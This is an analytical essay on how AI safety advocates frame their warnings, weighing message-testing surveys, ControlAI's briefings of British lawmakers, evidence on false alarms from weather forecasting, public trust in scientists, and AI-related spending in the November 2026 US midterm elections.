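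Some advocates have also moved away from the phrase. In July 2026, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation with money from Anthropic, began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI "safeguards" (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). After the November elections, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy used another name, declaring that "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*).

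Advocates who still use the phrase "AI safety" disagree about what it requires. In *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a dispute between advocates who want developers to stop making AI more capable and those who want the developers they consider most responsible to stay ahead. The two camps could disagree about whether Anthropic should train a stronger model, with both citing AI safety as their reason.

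### "Doomer" and "hype"

In the 2000s, people on internet forums used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. In debates about AI, the word strictly means someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but opponents also use it for people who only want regulation. An economist who puts the risk at 5% and wants independent audits can get the same label as a campaigner who expects extinction and wants a worldwide ban.

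Investors and officials who want AI to develop quickly use the label "doomer" most. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using public alarm to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed attempts to tell the public about AI risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

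The charge of "hype" comes from critics of the industry, such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who see warnings of extinction as advertising. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a warning that stifles the industry would be a poor advertisement for it. Sacks's version partly reconciles them, since a large company could gain from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. That argument doesn't apply to advocates who have no stake in a company, though listeners may not know which advocates have one.

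Some of the people who warn about AI also build it, which gives outsiders a reason for suspicion. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

Violence has made the label "doomer" more damaging. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack, and Transformer found that the people celebrating it online were mostly from outside the safety movement. Even so, opponents can now link talk of extinction to arson. No published experiment seems to show how much the word "doomer" lowers people's trust in the person it describes.

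### Starting with jobs and children

Some advocates recommend campaigning on harms that people already fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by sex, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

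The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. Under the simplest scoring method, a message picked as most likely 700 times and least likely 1,400 times would score (700 − 1,400) ÷ 3,500, or −0.2.

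| Theme | Average result | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Especially strong among people over 65 |
| Children | High | The three messages did about equally well |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Did best with Trump voters and the oldest group |
| Inequality | Low | Ages 25 to 34 were the most receptive |
| Mental health | Low | One message about an AI therapist pulled the average down |
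| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of the six themes among ages 18 to 24 |

In the abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk came last "across all demographics". But in their results section, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and the youngest adults ranked it above two others. Transformer repeated the abstract's version, which makes the finding seem more uniform than it was.

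A theme can come last in this test and still persuade people. Participants had to choose a worst message every time, so the scores average roughly zero and some themes must fall below it, even if every message would move people to act. Participants also reported only what would make them act, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. The ranking depends on just three messages per theme, so a single message can matter a lot. Without the AI therapist message, the mental health theme's average rose to about zero.

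Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and another of the four authors works for the campaign agency Blue State. They chose the themes and wrote the messages. Even so, their finding on jobs was not the one a campaigner would most want, because people in their focus groups worried about work but seldom saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

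The researchers suggest three reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these ideas come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct evidence the ideas apply to AI.

Their aim is still partly to prevent catastrophe. They argue that a campaign about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against more extreme dangers. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They don't claim this would happen automatically. Public anger could just as easily end in age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about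 a system that escapes control.

### Saying "extinction" out loud

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants people to say what they fear. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written to accompany his book, he gives four reasons. People trust a speaker less when they notice he doesn't really care about the issue he is raising. Frank talk is received better than advocates expect. Rules against deepfakes or terrorism won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. There may also be too little time to lead the public gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

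Only the first two are claims about credibility, and his evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. At one dinner, other guests suggested that AI might help terrorists, or help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The story shows that advocates can underestimate a listener. It doesn't show that candour persuades the unconvinced, because the official was already worried.

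Soares also points to the endorsements for his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before publication, he reports approaching seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking response to a book with such a blunt title. He also reports less favourable results. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. Politicians risk little by praising a book in private, so their refusal to do so in public may be the better measure of how risky the subject still seemed.

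Soares and a friend who helped draft California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill's mildness made it suspicious, because someone who believed everyone might die would hardly ask companies for annual reports. He concedes that the facts fit both accounts. The later success of the milder SB 53 supports his friend's view of how to pass a bill, though Soares would reply that SB 53 wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

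The campaign group ControlAI has tried candour on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with British parliamentarians in person and 14 with only their staff. About 42% of the sample sat in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords, and 22% in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

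Parliamentary staff and MPs had warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. She said the first ten were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the signatories began to bring in colleagues. ControlAI says it has briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and has at least 110 UK lawmakers in its coalition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* adds that British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists, and that 11 MPs sponsored an amendment on superintelligence.

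These figures disprove the prediction that nobody would sign. They don't show that candour works better than another approach, because ControlAI had no comparison group that heard about fraud or jobs. Lawmakers also chose whether to accept a meeting, and those who did were probably more interested than the rest. MPs made up 42% of the 140, or about 59 people, which is fewer than one in ten of the 650 in the Commons. García Martínez herself names two other causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. If she is right, a present harm helped make lawmakers more receptive to a warning about extinction.

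The statement is also milder than ControlAI's campaign, which now seeks a ban on superintelligence. The statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Some signatories have called for a ban, but a journalist would be wrong to describe all 100 as supporters of one.

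### Letting each group keep its own cause

In a coalition, advocates don't have to choose between the two messages, because each group campaigns on its own concern: a parents' group on chatbots, a union on jobs, and researchers on loss of control. The groups work together on measures that would help them all. Under Seismic's plan, by contrast, people who mainly fear catastrophe would talk about a more popular subject.

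Transformer argues that the safety movement needs such allies because it is too small and inward-looking. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, carrying signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER" (GPUs are the chips that train AI). Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told the magazine that people already harmed by AI will fight hardest. He thinks Congress will act on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains.

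Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a mass movement would be a mistake. He sees the safety community's main assets as the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he thinks a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects more popular concerns, such as data centres and children, to displace extinction risk in any law that passes. The defeat of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws suggests that a mixed coalition can at least block a bill, but Leicht's worry is about the laws such a coalition would write.

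Allies can also damage one another's reputations. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. A coalition of dozens of groups could not dismiss an ally so easily.

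A shared statement reduces this problem if it is narrow enough. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include both the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and none of them has to defend the others' views on anything else.

### The suspicion of bait and switch

Campaigners invite accusations of bait and switch if they recruit people to protect children and then ask them to support limits on frontier models. Soares thinks listeners sense the switch even when nobody points it out, because the arguments seem slightly off. Andreessen's complaint about hidden money is a hostile version of the same charge.

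Advocates can honestly lead with one concern while holding another, just as a doctor who thinks smoking is dangerous mainly because it causes cancer may talk to a teenager about bad breath. An accusation of dishonesty becomes fair when the policy wouldn't help the people the campaign invoked. One check is whether the measure would still make sense if advanced AI posed no danger of extinction. A rule that companies must test how chatbots respond to suicidal users would, and so would protection for whistleblowers, because an employee could report either kind of danger. A ban on training models above a certain size fails as a child-protection measure, since companion chatbots can run on much smaller ones.

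Campaign groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules have given voters reason to wonder who is behind them. In the 2026 midterms, the Public First network, which favours binding rules for frontier developers, spent money on Democrats through a group called Jobs and Democracy and on Republicans through one called Defending Our Values. The industry's network used the names Think Big and American Mission. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.) Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters couldn't learn from either phrase that AI companies or investors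 have an interest in the race.

Nobody seems to have tested whether voters trust a children's campaign less after learning that its founders fear human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues measured the appeal of messages, but not how audiences react when they discover the larger plan. They published the plan openly, which counts in their favour but also gives opponents a document to quote.

### Crying wolf

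Safety advocates may lose credibility if the public mistakes warnings about future AI systems for warnings about current products. People who don't see ChatGPT killing anyone may conclude that the warnings were false, and then disbelieve later ones when the danger is real. Headlines that put "AI threatens" beside "chatbot boss" encourage this confusion between future and current systems, and the US government's use of "Super Intelligence" could make it more common.

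In a post in August 2025, Sacks prematurely declared the "doomer" forecasts wrong because no company had raced ahead to a godlike AI. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of that kind, had put the decisive events in 2027, so none of the predictions that mattered to his argument had failed when he wrote.

Some warnings have been early. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a tiny language model by later standards, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who remembered this had some reason to be sceptical when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026, though a model that beats human experts at finding software flaws is very different from GPT-2.

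How much credibility an advocate should lose after a year without catastrophe depends on what they predicted. Suppose you think it equally likely that the advocate is right and that there is no danger at all. If they predicted a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, or about 1% a year, one uneventful year should lower your confidence in them only from 50% to 49.7%. If they predicted a 90% chance within three years, with the same risk each year, the chance of catastrophe in the first year would be about 54%. One uneventful year should then lower your confidence to about 32%, and three uneventful years to about 9%.

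Candour in Soares's sense therefore needn't mean certainty. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is one in ten can say so plainly and lose almost no credibility when a year passes without one. If the warning is about a kind of system that nobody has built, that year doesn't test the warning. But listeners can see this only if the advocate has described the system clearly enough for them to tell it apart from the chatbot on their phones.

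Research on weather warnings gives mixed evidence on the effects of false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after the hurricanes of 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they left. People may forgive a false hurricane alarm more easily because they can follow the forecasts on television for days and see how the storm changed course.

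The effect may also depend on how forecasters express themselves. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not clearly change whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both their compliance and their decisions.

None of this applies directly to AI. People learn within hours whether a tornado came, and they hear from the same weather service each time. AI warnings come from many people with different forecasts, and if regulation prevented a catastrophe, the warnings about it would look like false alarms.

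According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various surveys say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has held steady so far. They treat the lack of growth as a failure, but it could also mean that three years of warnings without a disaster have not worn the public out. However, the surveys don't measure whether people trust those who describe the danger.

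In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more careful criticism than the label "doomer". They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

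If Kapoor and colleagues are right, advocates who treat every new test record as the start of a countdown will keep seeming to raise false alarms, even while the technology advances as they predicted. Kapoor and colleagues also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A campaign for resilience would largely avoid the charge of bait and switch, because hospitals that can recover from a cyberattack are better off whether a criminal or a runaway AI system launched it. Advocates who fear a sudden takeover would answer that no hospital can prepare for that, and Kapoor and colleagues would have to show that such a takeover is unlikely enough to ignore.

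### Whom people trust to warn them

The public trusts scientists much more than AI companies. Pew found in October 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. In a separate Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

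These results don't include a score for safety advocates, who include university scientists, company heads and full-time campaigners. ControlAI's statement cites "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs" together, but a listener may trust the Nobel winners because of their prizes and doubt the CEOs because they own shares in their companies. Distrust might even make a company head's warning more convincing, since people often believe an admission that seems to go against the speaker's interest. The warning loses that advantage if listeners think it is marketing.

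Scientists may worry that the public will trust them less if they campaign. Pew found that 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, while 48% wanted them to stick to establishing facts. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this worry in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans posts by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to a call for a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

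That study is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much credibility scientists lose by speaking out. It suggests that they risk less by warning of a danger than by recommending a policy, and that the risk depends on which policy they recommend. But climate change was already a familiar subject, and the fictional scientist never predicted human extinction, so an AI researcher who calls for a ban on superintelligence might lose more or less trust than he did.

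### What the 2026 elections tested

Candidates backed by "pro-safety" groups did well in the November 2026 midterms, but the results are little help in judging whether voters believed warnings of catastrophe. Gage (2026) points out in *The AI Factions* that the "pro-safety" label covers groups with different aims. The Public First network fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance object mainly to who controls AI, and want to make the industry's money a liability for politicians. "Pro-safety" groups spent $44.4 million on the elections, out of $72.3 million spent by groups on both sides.

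| Groups | What they mainly want | General-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | One light federal law in place of state rules | Lost its three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First network | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; four of the five Republicans that Gage names lost |
| Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance | Less political power for the AI industry | All 11 of their targets lost |

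The last result is less impressive than it looks. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, was on both groups' lists, so the 11 targets were ten people, and nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing can explain every loss except that of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat.

Party mattered more than AI policy even where the two sides supported opposing candidates. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but most of the Republicans it supported also lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged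 that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

The campaign messages were mostly about present problems. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and state governors' races in which Democrats or their allies advertised on "tech accountability" (*The AI Election*, 2026). The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption. Promises to protect children and warnings about AI's dangers were less common. The group argues that so many campaigns would not have chosen the subject without testing it first. That is reasonable, but campaigns also copy one another, and they tested attacks on billionaires and electricity bills. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

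AI safety campaigners can fairly claim that supporting AI regulation didn't hurt their candidates, but they can't claim a mandate to act on extinction risk. The evidence they are most likely to be tempted to cite for one is a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters cited corruption, living costs and the Iran war. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes both people who fear an AI takeover and people who don't want a noisy data centre near their home.
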